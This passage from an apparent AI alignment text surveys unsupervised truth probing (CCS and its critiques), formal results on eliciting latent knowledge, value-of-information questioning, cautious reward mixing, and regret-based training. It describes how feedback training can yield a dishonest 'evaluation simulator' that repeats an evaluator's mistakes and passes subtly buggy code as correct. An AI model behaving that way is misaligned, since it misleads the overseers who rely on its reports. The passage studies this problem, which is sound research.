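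The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would achieve that too, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Suppose there are just two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" The table gives the loss for six possible probes.

| Probe gives a high number to | Cats: Yes | Cats: No | Sum: Yes | Sum: No | Average loss |
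|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (undecided) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| nothing (all false) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| true texts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| false texts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| texts ending in "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| texts ending in "No" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The loss rules out the first two probes but can't separate the other four. Step 3 rules out the two that depend only on the last word, because after the subtraction any weighted sum has the same average over the "Yes" texts as over the "No" texts. The remaining two probes track truth and its exact reverse. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose between the two without labels. "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" is false whichever of its parts is false,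 so a model that handles "and" correctly should put it in the false group, which identifies that group.

CCS worked fairly well. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it wasn't just learning a quirk of one task. When the researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. (Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the model may have been thrown by the odd format more than by the falsehoods.)

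A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did almost as well, scoring 70.1% without a consistency loss. It finds the direction in which the differences between the two halves of each pair vary most. Burns and colleagues took this result as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it is easy to find in a model's activations.

### Burns's case for a short list

CCS can't by itself distinguish what a model believes from what the model expects a person to say, since both can be consistent. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, argued in 2022 that this could be overcome because a model would have only a few such "truth-like" features. Burns offered each step of the argument as a tentative hypothesis:

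1. A model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It is often useful for a model to work out whether something is true, or whether people would call it true. It is seldom useful to work out whether Bill Gates would call it true, unless the text brings him up.
2. A search can list all of these features. After finding one, it could look for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first.
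3. One feature on the list is the model's own belief.
4. A few bits of information are then enough to pick it out. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

People could supply those bits by answering a few questions on which the candidates disagree. Burns hoped to identify the right candidate without those answers. On a question that no human can answer, the feature for "what a human would say" should be close to 50%, while the feature for a superhuman model's own belief should be far from 50%. Burns guessed that the models of the time had only the human feature, and that the feature for the model's own belief would appear as models came to know more than people.

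The second step applies diversification to probes and has the same weakness. Benoit and colleagues proved that a set of hypotheses can be very diverse without containing a good one. The test for the last bit also assumes that people are unsure whenever they are ignorant. That assumption fails for popular misconceptions, where "what a human would say" is confident and wrong.

### Any feature of the questions passes the test

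Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency test rules out far less than it seems to. Let h be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains the letter k. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then, for every question:

- L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
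- L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

Neither loss can go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and its answers are the values of h. The two questions about cats and the sum are a small example of this. They allow four features, and all four had the same loss in the table. Most of the training sets in the CCS paper had 600 questions, which allow 2^600 features, or about 4 × 10^180.

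Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers intermediate values. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 to "Are cats mammals? No". Replacing each number by one minus itself reverses the answer and gives 0.2 and 0.7. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from one, so the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss would change from 0.09 to 0.04, but only because it measures closeness to 0 and not closeness to 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻) and one minus each of them, which gives 0.04 both times. With this correction, making such replacements on a chosen set of questions can turn any probe into a probe for any other feature without changing the total loss.

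The theorems don't determine which feature a probe will learn in practice. They show that a suitable function exists, but CCS can learn only weighted sums of a model's activations, and most arbitrary features may not be available in that form. Which of the available features it learns depends on the inductive bias created by the prompt, the model and the optimization method. CCS could still find truth reliably if truth were always the most prominent feature, but its success would then depend mainly on how models happen to represent truth rather than on the logical argument for the method.

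### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding other features to the prompts. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS, PCA and a clustering method all identified the sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance, when it was included. PCA and clustering detected the extra word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on the correct labels could still identify the sentiment, so the sentiment was still in the activations but was no longer the most prominent feature. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, however, the correct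 answer stayed more prominent than the extra word, and PCA and clustering still found it.

A reader objected on an online forum that the banana probe shouldn't have a low loss in the first place. Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give both a 1, and the consistency loss would be as high as it can be. One of the researchers answered that the probe learns a combination of the extra word and the label before it:

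| Extra word | p if the label is "positive" | p if the label is "negative" | Answer after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is the probe from the theorem. It has zero loss, and its averaged answer depends only on the extra word. The subtraction in step 3 removes the label but not the combination of label and extra word, because bananas and sheds are equally common in both groups. A better subtraction could not easily remove this combination and keep the intended feature, which also combines the label with something else, since a text is true if its label matches the sentiment of the review.

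That settles the logical point, but a weighted sum can compute such a combination only if the model already represents it along its own direction. The researcher said unpublished plots showed this for some of the added features. The reader doubted that it was common, because ordinary probes would then often fail when an irrelevant feature changed, and they usually don't. The researcher replied that ordinary probes would normally learn the more prominent simple feature, and called the wider claim speculation. So the explanation fits the banana result, but it is still uncertain how often models represent such combinations.

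Real questions don't end with "Banana", so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random after each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. An instruction-tuned model showed the same pattern only when her opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only be detecting whether "positive" or "negative" in the final answer matches the word attributed to Alice, rather than anything like a representation of her beliefs.

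That shortcut isn't available in the experiment with an implied opinion. The prompt gives worked examples in which Alice sorts texts by topic. She answers correctly except on texts about companies, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt then presents a new text without her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer and the rest predicted the right one, though the probes differed only in their random starting point. They did relatively well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer, and a different model was hardly affected. This result is weaker than the others but more worrying, because the successful and unsuccessful probes had the same training data and the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

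Farquhar and colleagues also disputed the claim that a model has few truth-like features. Internet text comes from people with all kinds of politics, cultures and superstitions, so representing what each of them believes helps a model predict it. More rules of logic wouldn't eliminate these candidates, because a model can represent someone whose beliefs are coherent but wrong. The team argued separately that a superintelligent model could represent other superintelligent minds, which would be just as confident on questions that no human can answer. Burns's test for the last bit would not exclude the beliefs of those minds.

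The team acknowledged having no solid evidence that the list is long. Its experiments also don't quite contradict Burns, because he had made an exception for views that the prompt brings up, and the prompts mentioned Alice. But real documents often mention people with opinions, so that exception could cover a large share of the cases where people would want to use the method.

### Distractions that occur naturally

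Later work has tried more realistic features and newer methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added one of three irrelevant features to a randomly chosen solution. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said a professor had given the same answer as that solution. The other versions changed the solution's punctuation or tense.

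Sycophancy lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and altering tense by no more than 2. The harm therefore seems to depend on how prominent the irrelevant feature is to the model, which matches Farquhar and colleagues' explanation. These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and different features may be prominent to more capable models.

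Canavan and colleagues also used data in which both features occurred naturally, and the methods mostly found the more prominent feature even when the prompt described the other one in plain English. One dataset contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except some of the ensembles tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. On comments from news sites, when the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method tracked toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness.

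Two of the study's remedies resemble Burns's plan. One adds labelled examples from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of two numbers, in the hope of excluding the wrong features. The other builds an ensemble of up to 256 probes, in case one of them finds the intended feature. Canavan and colleagues describe combining the two remedies as finding candidates without labels and then using easy labels to select the truthful one.

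The combined version is a weighted average. Each probe's weight grows with its AUROC on the easy task, which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Under the paper's formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance (0.5). If one probe out of 128 scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, that probe would have only about 30% of the total weight.

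Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political feature in the political statements but not toxicity in the news comments, and no method was reliable across the tests. One likely reason is that easy questions don't distinguish these candidates well. Nearly everyone agrees that 80 is larger than 50, whatever their politics, so "true", "what a professor would say" and "what a left-wing person would say" all fit the easy labels. To separate them, someone has to label a case where they differ.

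Changing the method hasn't removed the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most salient feature left after the subtraction in step 3. It proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and doing the subtraction within each, but this didn't noticeably help when Canavan and colleagues tried it against sycophancy.

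*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In a test designed to make the algorithm fail, the model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the "right" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing. The test matters for values because nobody could have guessed this preference from the instructions. Consistency can recover an idea of poetic quality that the model already has, but not what a particular person likes.

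Another test mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that a country should recognize a right to bear arms. An ideal method would give the value judgements middling scores, because they have no objectively correct answer. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the mathematical solutions. This share would approach 100% if a method gave confident scores only to mathematics, and would be 50% if the scores for both kinds of statement had the same distribution. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60%, and one classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The mixture is artificial, and some methods failed by learning to distinguish mathematics from politics. Even so, if a method meant to find truth confidently marks one answer to a question of value as correct, it could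 do more harm than a method that fails visibly.

### An impossibility result for feedback

CCS searches inside an existing model. A more obvious plan is to train a model to answer honestly by rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge" and warned that a model might learn to say what a human would believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this warning.

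Their formal model is a diagram of causes and effects, containing facts about the world, the agent's answer and the reward. Some facts are latent, meaning that the developers can't observe them, so the reward can't depend on them directly. In one example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and has to report whether the sun was shining, which the developers can't see. Four definitions carry the argument:

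- An answer is truthful if it is correct.
- An answer is honest if it is the one that the agent itself considers most probable.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest expected reward available in each of them.
- An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

The evaluator, which may be a person or an automated check, rewards the answers it rates most likely to be right. If it makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

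The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and its proof is little more than the following argument. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. Later, the agent has to assess code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" earn the same reward throughout training. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all situations therefore also earns perfect reward in training. If the training method could produce any robustly capable agent, it could produce this one, which will call code with subtle bugs correct.

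This tie is like the one between the top digit and the bottom digit, and the conclusion is similarly limited. Friedl and colleagues prove that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but they don't prove that it will or give a probability. They also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions make the result stronger in one way, because the difficulty remains even when both sides have the same concepts.

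The theorem depends most on the assumption that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The paper's abstract leaves this condition out and states that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Under the formal definition, a method counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. Every network has biases, so real training does favour some agents over others, but a bias towards honesty would make the theorem inapplicable only if the developers had good reason to believe in it.

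Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to use an evaluator that never makes mistakes, but we can hardly expect to have one for superhuman systems. A more practical way is to make feedback depend on more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. CCS is an early attempt at this, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a method that searches activations still needs a basis for selecting the truth over the evaluator's opinion, and consistency doesn't provide one.

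### Few candidates, few bits

The second half of Burns's argument holds. If someone had a short list that included the right feature, a few answers would identify it, as a single label did with two DivDis heads. The first half has too little support to rely on. Consistency alone allows a separate candidate for every way of answering the questions. Models may represent only a few of these prominently, but nobody has shown this, and the most prominent ones have included a random word, Alice's opinion and political leaning. Canavan and colleagues still got an unreliable result when they used as many as 256 candidates and easy labels.

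To separate what is true from what people believe, the few bits also have to come from questions that people generally get wrong but someone can answer correctly. Experts know some of these answers, which is how they correct popular misconceptions, but no one knows them beyond the limit of human knowledge, where developers most need the method.

Values are easier to judge. Ordinary people can judge the difference between happy people and videos of happy people once somebody describes it to them, and they don't need to know anything that the AI knows better. But values have no logical structure to search for. A preference for videos is as consistent as a preference for people, so testing for consistency can't add the right candidate to the list or bring the important question to anyone's attention.

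## Ignoring differences that do not change what to do

We can sometimes use consequences to decide which questions about values are worth raising, although consistency can't settle this. A disagreement between hypotheses needs attention only if it changes the best action and the wrong choice would have serious consequences. If two hypotheses lead to the same action, nobody needs to know which is right. If they lead to different actions but a mistake would matter little, the system can pick either.

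### Regret and the value of information

Suppose a system trained on videos of happy people has two hypotheses about its reward. It can spend its budget on helping people, making videos or some of each.

| Action | Value if people count | Value if videos count | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Make videos | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 | 6 |

An action's regret under a hypothesis is the value of the best available action under that hypothesis minus the action's own value. Helping people has no regret if people count and a regret of 10 if videos count. The compromise has a regret of 6 either way. A minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the compromise.

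The value of information is the amount by which a system expects to do better if it asks a question before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y)·V(b_y) − V(b),

where b is the system's current belief about what the user wants, b_y is its belief after hearing answer y, and V is the expected value of the best action given a belief. The system asks if this exceeds the cost of the question. If the two hypotheses in the table are equally likely, the best action now has an expected value of 5. Knowing the right hypothesis would raise that to 10, so the question is worth 5. If the system is already 90% sure that people count, the question is worth only 1. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, an answer that changes no belief, permission or action value can't be worth anything.

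A question's usefulness is different from how much it reduces uncertainty. Learning whether a label depends on the ink colour may halve the number of hypotheses, but it doesn't help if the system would do the same thing either way.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule in a guessing game. A correct guess earned 1 point if the answer was one of 100 animals and 10 points if it was one of 15 diseases. In their case study, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a method with a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped. Across four kinds of task, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of guessing games where each question deducted 0.05 points, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But when the deduction was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent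 with accurate beliefs would not expect to lose points by asking, so the language model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar rule with methods that try to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, those methods were about as accurate as the rule with one recent model but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In a simulated kitchen, each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. An agent using the rule satisfied about half of these preferences, nearly the same number as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. It also asked less when users could easily correct a mistake. However, the users were simulated, and a language model estimated how much they valued each outcome.

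### Cautious mixing

If the system can't ask, it can look for an action that is acceptable under several hypotheses. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested adding up the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Using log(1 + R) avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

| Action | Sum of rewards | Sum of log(1 + R) |
|---|---|---|
| Help people | 10 | 2.40 |
| Make videos | 10 | 2.40 |
| Some of each | 8 | 3.22 |

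Maximizing the plain sum leads to one of the extremes, while using logarithms leads to the compromise because each further point counts for less than the one before. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses why plain sums lead to extremes. A reader's summary of that essay describes someone who must choose between levers, knows that only one pays, and never sees the payouts. To maximize the expected payout, they should always pull the lever most likely to pay.

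Armstrong defends the logarithms by pointing out that people's values usually have diminishing returns. Most people have never worked out how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and they would give different answers, but few of those answers lead to a world without art or without people.

The compromise still has a price. If people are what counts, it loses 6 of the 10 available points. (ACE's cautious agent, which averaged its two candidate rewards, also reached fewer coins than the agent whose goal a person had chosen.)

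The choice of units can also change which action wins. Dividing every payoff in the table by ten changes nothing about the situation, but helping people now scores log 2 = 0.69 and the compromise scores 2 log 1.4 = 0.67, so the extreme action wins. Summing log R instead would remove this problem, because a change of units adds the same constant to every action's score, but someone would still have to decide what counts as zero.

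*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes a more general criticism of cautious rules, such as maximizing the minimum over several candidate values. Anyone who uses such a rule needs a good reason to think it will work, and anyone who has that reason can build it into an ordinary weighted average of the candidates, which can also trade caution off against other gains. The belief that human values have diminishing returns is one such reason.

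Armstrong thinks that such mixtures make the huge number of possible concepts manageable, just as statistics make the atoms in a room manageable. For example, nobody knows exactly how to balance liberty against the absence of pain, but a vast range of balances would produce very good worlds.

The comparison with atoms is only partly convincing. Statistics work for a gas because nearly all arrangements of its atoms produce the same pressure. But the rules that fit a training set split exactly in half on every new combination of features, so an unweighted average over them gives no guidance. Armstrong's example works because he has already limited the candidates to reasonable balances between two things people value.

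### When the candidates are opposites

Taking logarithms doesn't answer Filan's objection that a value and its reversal cancel out. Suppose R measures a bank balance on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other hypothesis is −R. The sum of logarithms is

log(1 + R) + log(1 − R) = log(1 − R²),

which is highest at R = 0. The system would therefore aim for a middling balance, which is the best outcome under neither hypothesis.

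Armstrong accepted this limit and called conservative mixing "more a placeholder than a full method". A goal of making paperclips mixes easily with human flourishing because a world can have more of both, but a goal of causing suffering does not. He also argued that strange departures from an established value tend to cancel out. Someone who has always valued human life at V might suddenly stop valuing it (0) or value it twice as much (2V), and these average to V. By the same logic, a complete reversal (−V) would cancel against 3V.

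This works only if the candidates are balanced around V. If they are balanced around zero, they cancel out, as Filan said, and we again need a prior to choose the centre.

Balancing candidates around the value a system already has can also remove caution that it needs. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that produces pieces of metal when people may want nails. Let V be the number of pieces of metal and U the number of true nails. The mirror image of U around V is 2V − U, which rewards metal and penalizes nails. The average of U and 2V − U is V, so an agent that gave both equal weight would make as much metal as possible. The essay notes that nobody considers 2V − U a sensible candidate for what people want. Unless someone judges which mirror images are plausible, the cancellation that helpfully removes the blockchain reversal would also remove the concern about nails.

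### Planning around unfamiliar features

A robot can also be cautious about features that its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and prefers that it use dirt paths rather than grass. She doesn't mention lava because her training map has none, but the robot later encounters it.

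The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote and w* the set she wants. The vector φ(ξ) counts the features along route ξ, and the average is over the routes a robot would take in training if it followed w̃. The number β is how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since no training route crosses lava, the lava count is always zero and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The weights Alice wrote therefore give the robot no evidence about that weight, and it stays as uncertain about it as it was under the prior.

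The robot then samples possible weights and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them, so the prior's range determines how cautious it is. Suppose crossing the lava would save 3 points compared with a detour. If the sampled weights on lava range from −10 to 10, the worst case for crossing is −7, so the robot takes the detour. If they range only from −2 to 2, the worst case is still a gain of 1, so the robot crosses.

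Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 5% lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. When it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no feature for lava, it still avoided lava much more often than a robot that took the written reward literally. All methods did worse when a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava squares then looked like targets. In another test, two sensors agreed throughout training, but later one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognized, which is like refusing to act on an image of a 1 above a 0.

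The method also needs a reference point, because worst-case planning compares amounts of reward and the scale's zero point is usually arbitrary. If the designers set one action's features to zero, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's starting state, which makes it stay put when it is very unsure. They found that the average features from training worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

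Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. It might also avoid a harmless new colour of paving. Minimizing regret is less cautious. If stepping on an unfamiliar object would either gain 100 points or lose 1, a worst-case planner walks round it to avoid losing the point. The regret of walking round could be 100, while the regret of stepping on it is at most 1, so a minimax-regret planner steps on it. In experiments on learning rewards through questions, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that minimax-regret plans had much lower true regret than worst-case plans.

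### Asking about side effects

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the robot ask, but only about features that a good plan would change. Their robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. It knows that it may change some features, such as its own position, and that it must never change others. It treats the rest as forbidden until the user gives permission. To find out which of these are worth asking about, the robot

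1. plans the best route as if it had permission for everything, and notes which features the route changes
2. plans again with various combinations of those features forbidden, and adds any further features that the new routes change
3. stops when no new features appear.

In the paper's example, a robot's quickest route makes a carpet dirty. If the carpet is off limits, the robot would move one of two boxes and open a door. If the boxes are off limits too, it would go around them and open the same door. So the carpet, the two boxes and that door are relevant. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because the best plan never changes them, whatever the user answers.

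If the user will answer only a few questions, the robot picks the questions that leave the smallest possible regret. Suppose a safe route takes 10 minutes, one through a closed door takes 8, and one across the carpet takes 4. If the robot asks about the door, it might miss the chance to save 6 minutes by crossing the carpet. If it asks about the carpet and the user says no, it might miss the chance to save 2 minutes by using the door. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

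The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, where the robot could ask about a set number of carpets before it moved. Their algorithm always found the best set to ask about by this measure, and was much faster than trying every set. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, every method did well. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same team, presents an algorithm for robots that start without any safe plan. It tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

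This approach rules out every side effect that lacks permission, so it doesn't require estimating how bad each one would be or comparing harms such as a stained carpet and a lost cat. The only stakes to measure are the time or reward the robot could gain.

But the method works because people have already chosen which features to list and left out details such as dust. Their list can still hide something that matters. Leaving a door open might let the cat escape, and a user who sees only the word "door" may not think of that. A complete list would be no better, because every route moves dust and air, so countless specks of dust would be relevant by the paper's definition.

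### Searching for the levels where a proxy fails

Regret can also guide training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese". The two goals lead to different behavior only in the few levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

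Standard training maximizes the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. The paper proves that training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce such a mouse. If an adversary instead chooses the levels with the highest regret, it will keep choosing mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, and the mouse's loss there could be close to 1. The paper also proves that an agent within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret loses at most ε on average, no matter how the mix of levels later changes.

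In experiments, standard training on random levels taught the mouse the wrong goal until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods taught it the right goal when this was true of only 1% of levels. In a second task, a dish was the proxy for the cheese, and in a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The strongest method succeeded in all three tasks even when the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour in only one training level in 100,000. Regret gives priority to disagreements that are rare but have serious consequences, which diversification did not do in the example of ink colour and medicine.

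That method used the exact best score for each level, which researchers can calculate for a small maze but not for most real tasks. A more practical version instead used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimated regret is low even when the true regret is high. In the task with keys and chests, this error made one regret-based method do worse than training on random levels. The methods also had trouble when separating levels were extremely rare. If there were none, success depended on whether the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

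Regret is still difficult to estimate. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tries to improve the estimates, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) prioritizes levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The second approach may be poor at exposing a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner would seldom reach cheese placed elsewhere, so levels with cheese elsewhere could look much like impossible ones.

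A more basic limitation is that the training assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in every level, including the rare ones. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese even when the cheese is away from the corner. Regret identifies the important cases, but someone must already have decided the right answer in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say future work could treat the true goal as uncertain in the rare levels.

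### Where the stakes come from

The main objection to choosing differences by their consequences is that measuring the stakes already requires a measure of value. The experiments support this objection. Dong and colleagues decided that a disease was worth ten times as much as an animal, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took their values from a language model, and the maze experiment had a correct reward. Zhang and colleagues needed fewer values, but relied on a list of features that people had chosen and a user who knew which changes were acceptable.

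A system could estimate the stakes using a broad set of candidate values instead of a single correct one. This works best when the candidates agree. If keeping a hospital's power on is the best action whether people value health, long life or pleasure, it has zero regret under all three, so the system doesn't need to know which candidate is right or how to compare them. Armstrong argues that a broad set can also reveal a compromise that is good under a wide range of trade-offs.

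When the candidates disagree, the system needs a common scale for their rewards. Suppose one hypothesis is that the correct dose of medicine matters, and another is that the label should match the ink colour. If the system rescales both to run from 0 to 10, a mismatched colour counts as much as an overdose. If it doesn't, whoever wrote the ink hypothesis could make it dominate by multiplying its rewards by a million. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses the wider difficulty of pursuing several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another, about which ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems.

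The system also can't detect that something matters if every candidate leaves it out. If all of them measure happiness by smiles and laughter, switching off everyone's consciousness has no regret under any of them as long as people keep smiling and laughing. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes the same point about missing variables, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often set variables its objective ignores to extreme values.

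Adding more candidate values would help with consciousness, but a set containing every possible value would be useless, because every difference would matter greatly under at least one of them. Someone still has to judge that consciousness belongs in the set and ink colour doesn't.

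## How many questions about cases people must answer

People can supply such judgements one case at a time, for instance by saying how to label a 1 above a 0. But they can give a system only a limited number of them, called its oversight budget. Whether the budget is large enough depends mainly on how many hypotheses the system gives significant weight before it receives any judgements.

### Twenty features and three priors

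A yes-or-no answer rules out the hypotheses that predicted the opposite answer. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining, so identifying one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case.

Suppose 20 features were either all present or all absent in every training example, with the label "yes" when they were present and "no" when they were absent. The number of answers it takes to find the right rule depends on the prior:

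| What the prior allows | Hypotheses | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one feature matters | 20 | 5 |
| Any non-empty set of features may be jointly required | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Any rule that fits the training data | 2^1,048,574 | 1,048,574 |

If exactly one feature matters, five cases are enough. Every number from 1 to 20 is a sum of some of the numbers 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For each of these five, the system shows a case containing only the features whose sum includes it:

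| Part of the sum | Features present in the case | Answer if feature 13 matters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 to 20 | no |
| 8 | 8 to 15 | yes |
| 4 | 4 to 7, 12 to 15, and 20 | yes |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15, 18 and 19 | no |
| 1 | all the odd numbers | yes |

Adding up the rows with a "yes" gives 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

If several features may be jointly required, the system can ask about one case per feature, with only that feature missing. If the answer is "no" when only feature 7 is missing, feature 7 is required. With 20 features, this takes 20 questions. Nineteen would not be enough, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 524,288 sets of required features, about half of those possible.

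Questions that work well under one prior work poorly under the other. One example is a case that has only the odd-numbered features. If exactly one feature matters, either answer rules out ten of the 20 hypotheses. If any set of features may be required, a "no" rules out only the 1,023 sets that contain only odd-numbered features, about 0.1% of the total. The same answer rules out a much smaller share of the hypotheses because the system started with a weaker assumption.

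If every rule is allowed, an answer about one combination doesn't help predict the others, so each of the 1,048,574 unseen combinations needs its own answer. At ten seconds each, that would take one person 364 eight-hour days.

### What spoils the arithmetic

People sometimes answer incorrectly. If each answer has a 10% chance of error, all five are right only 59% of the time, and one mistake can lead to an unrelated feature. For example, a wrong answer to the second question turns 13 into 5. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success to 96%, but it takes 25 answers. It also works only if the errors are independent, and a person who misunderstands a case will probably misunderstand it every time.

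Some cases are impossible to build or to understand. The five-question scheme needs an example with only features 8 to 15. If the features are strokes of handwritten digits, that example may be a scribble with no correct label. Nobody can show a world of smiling bodies without consciousness, although a person can describe one.

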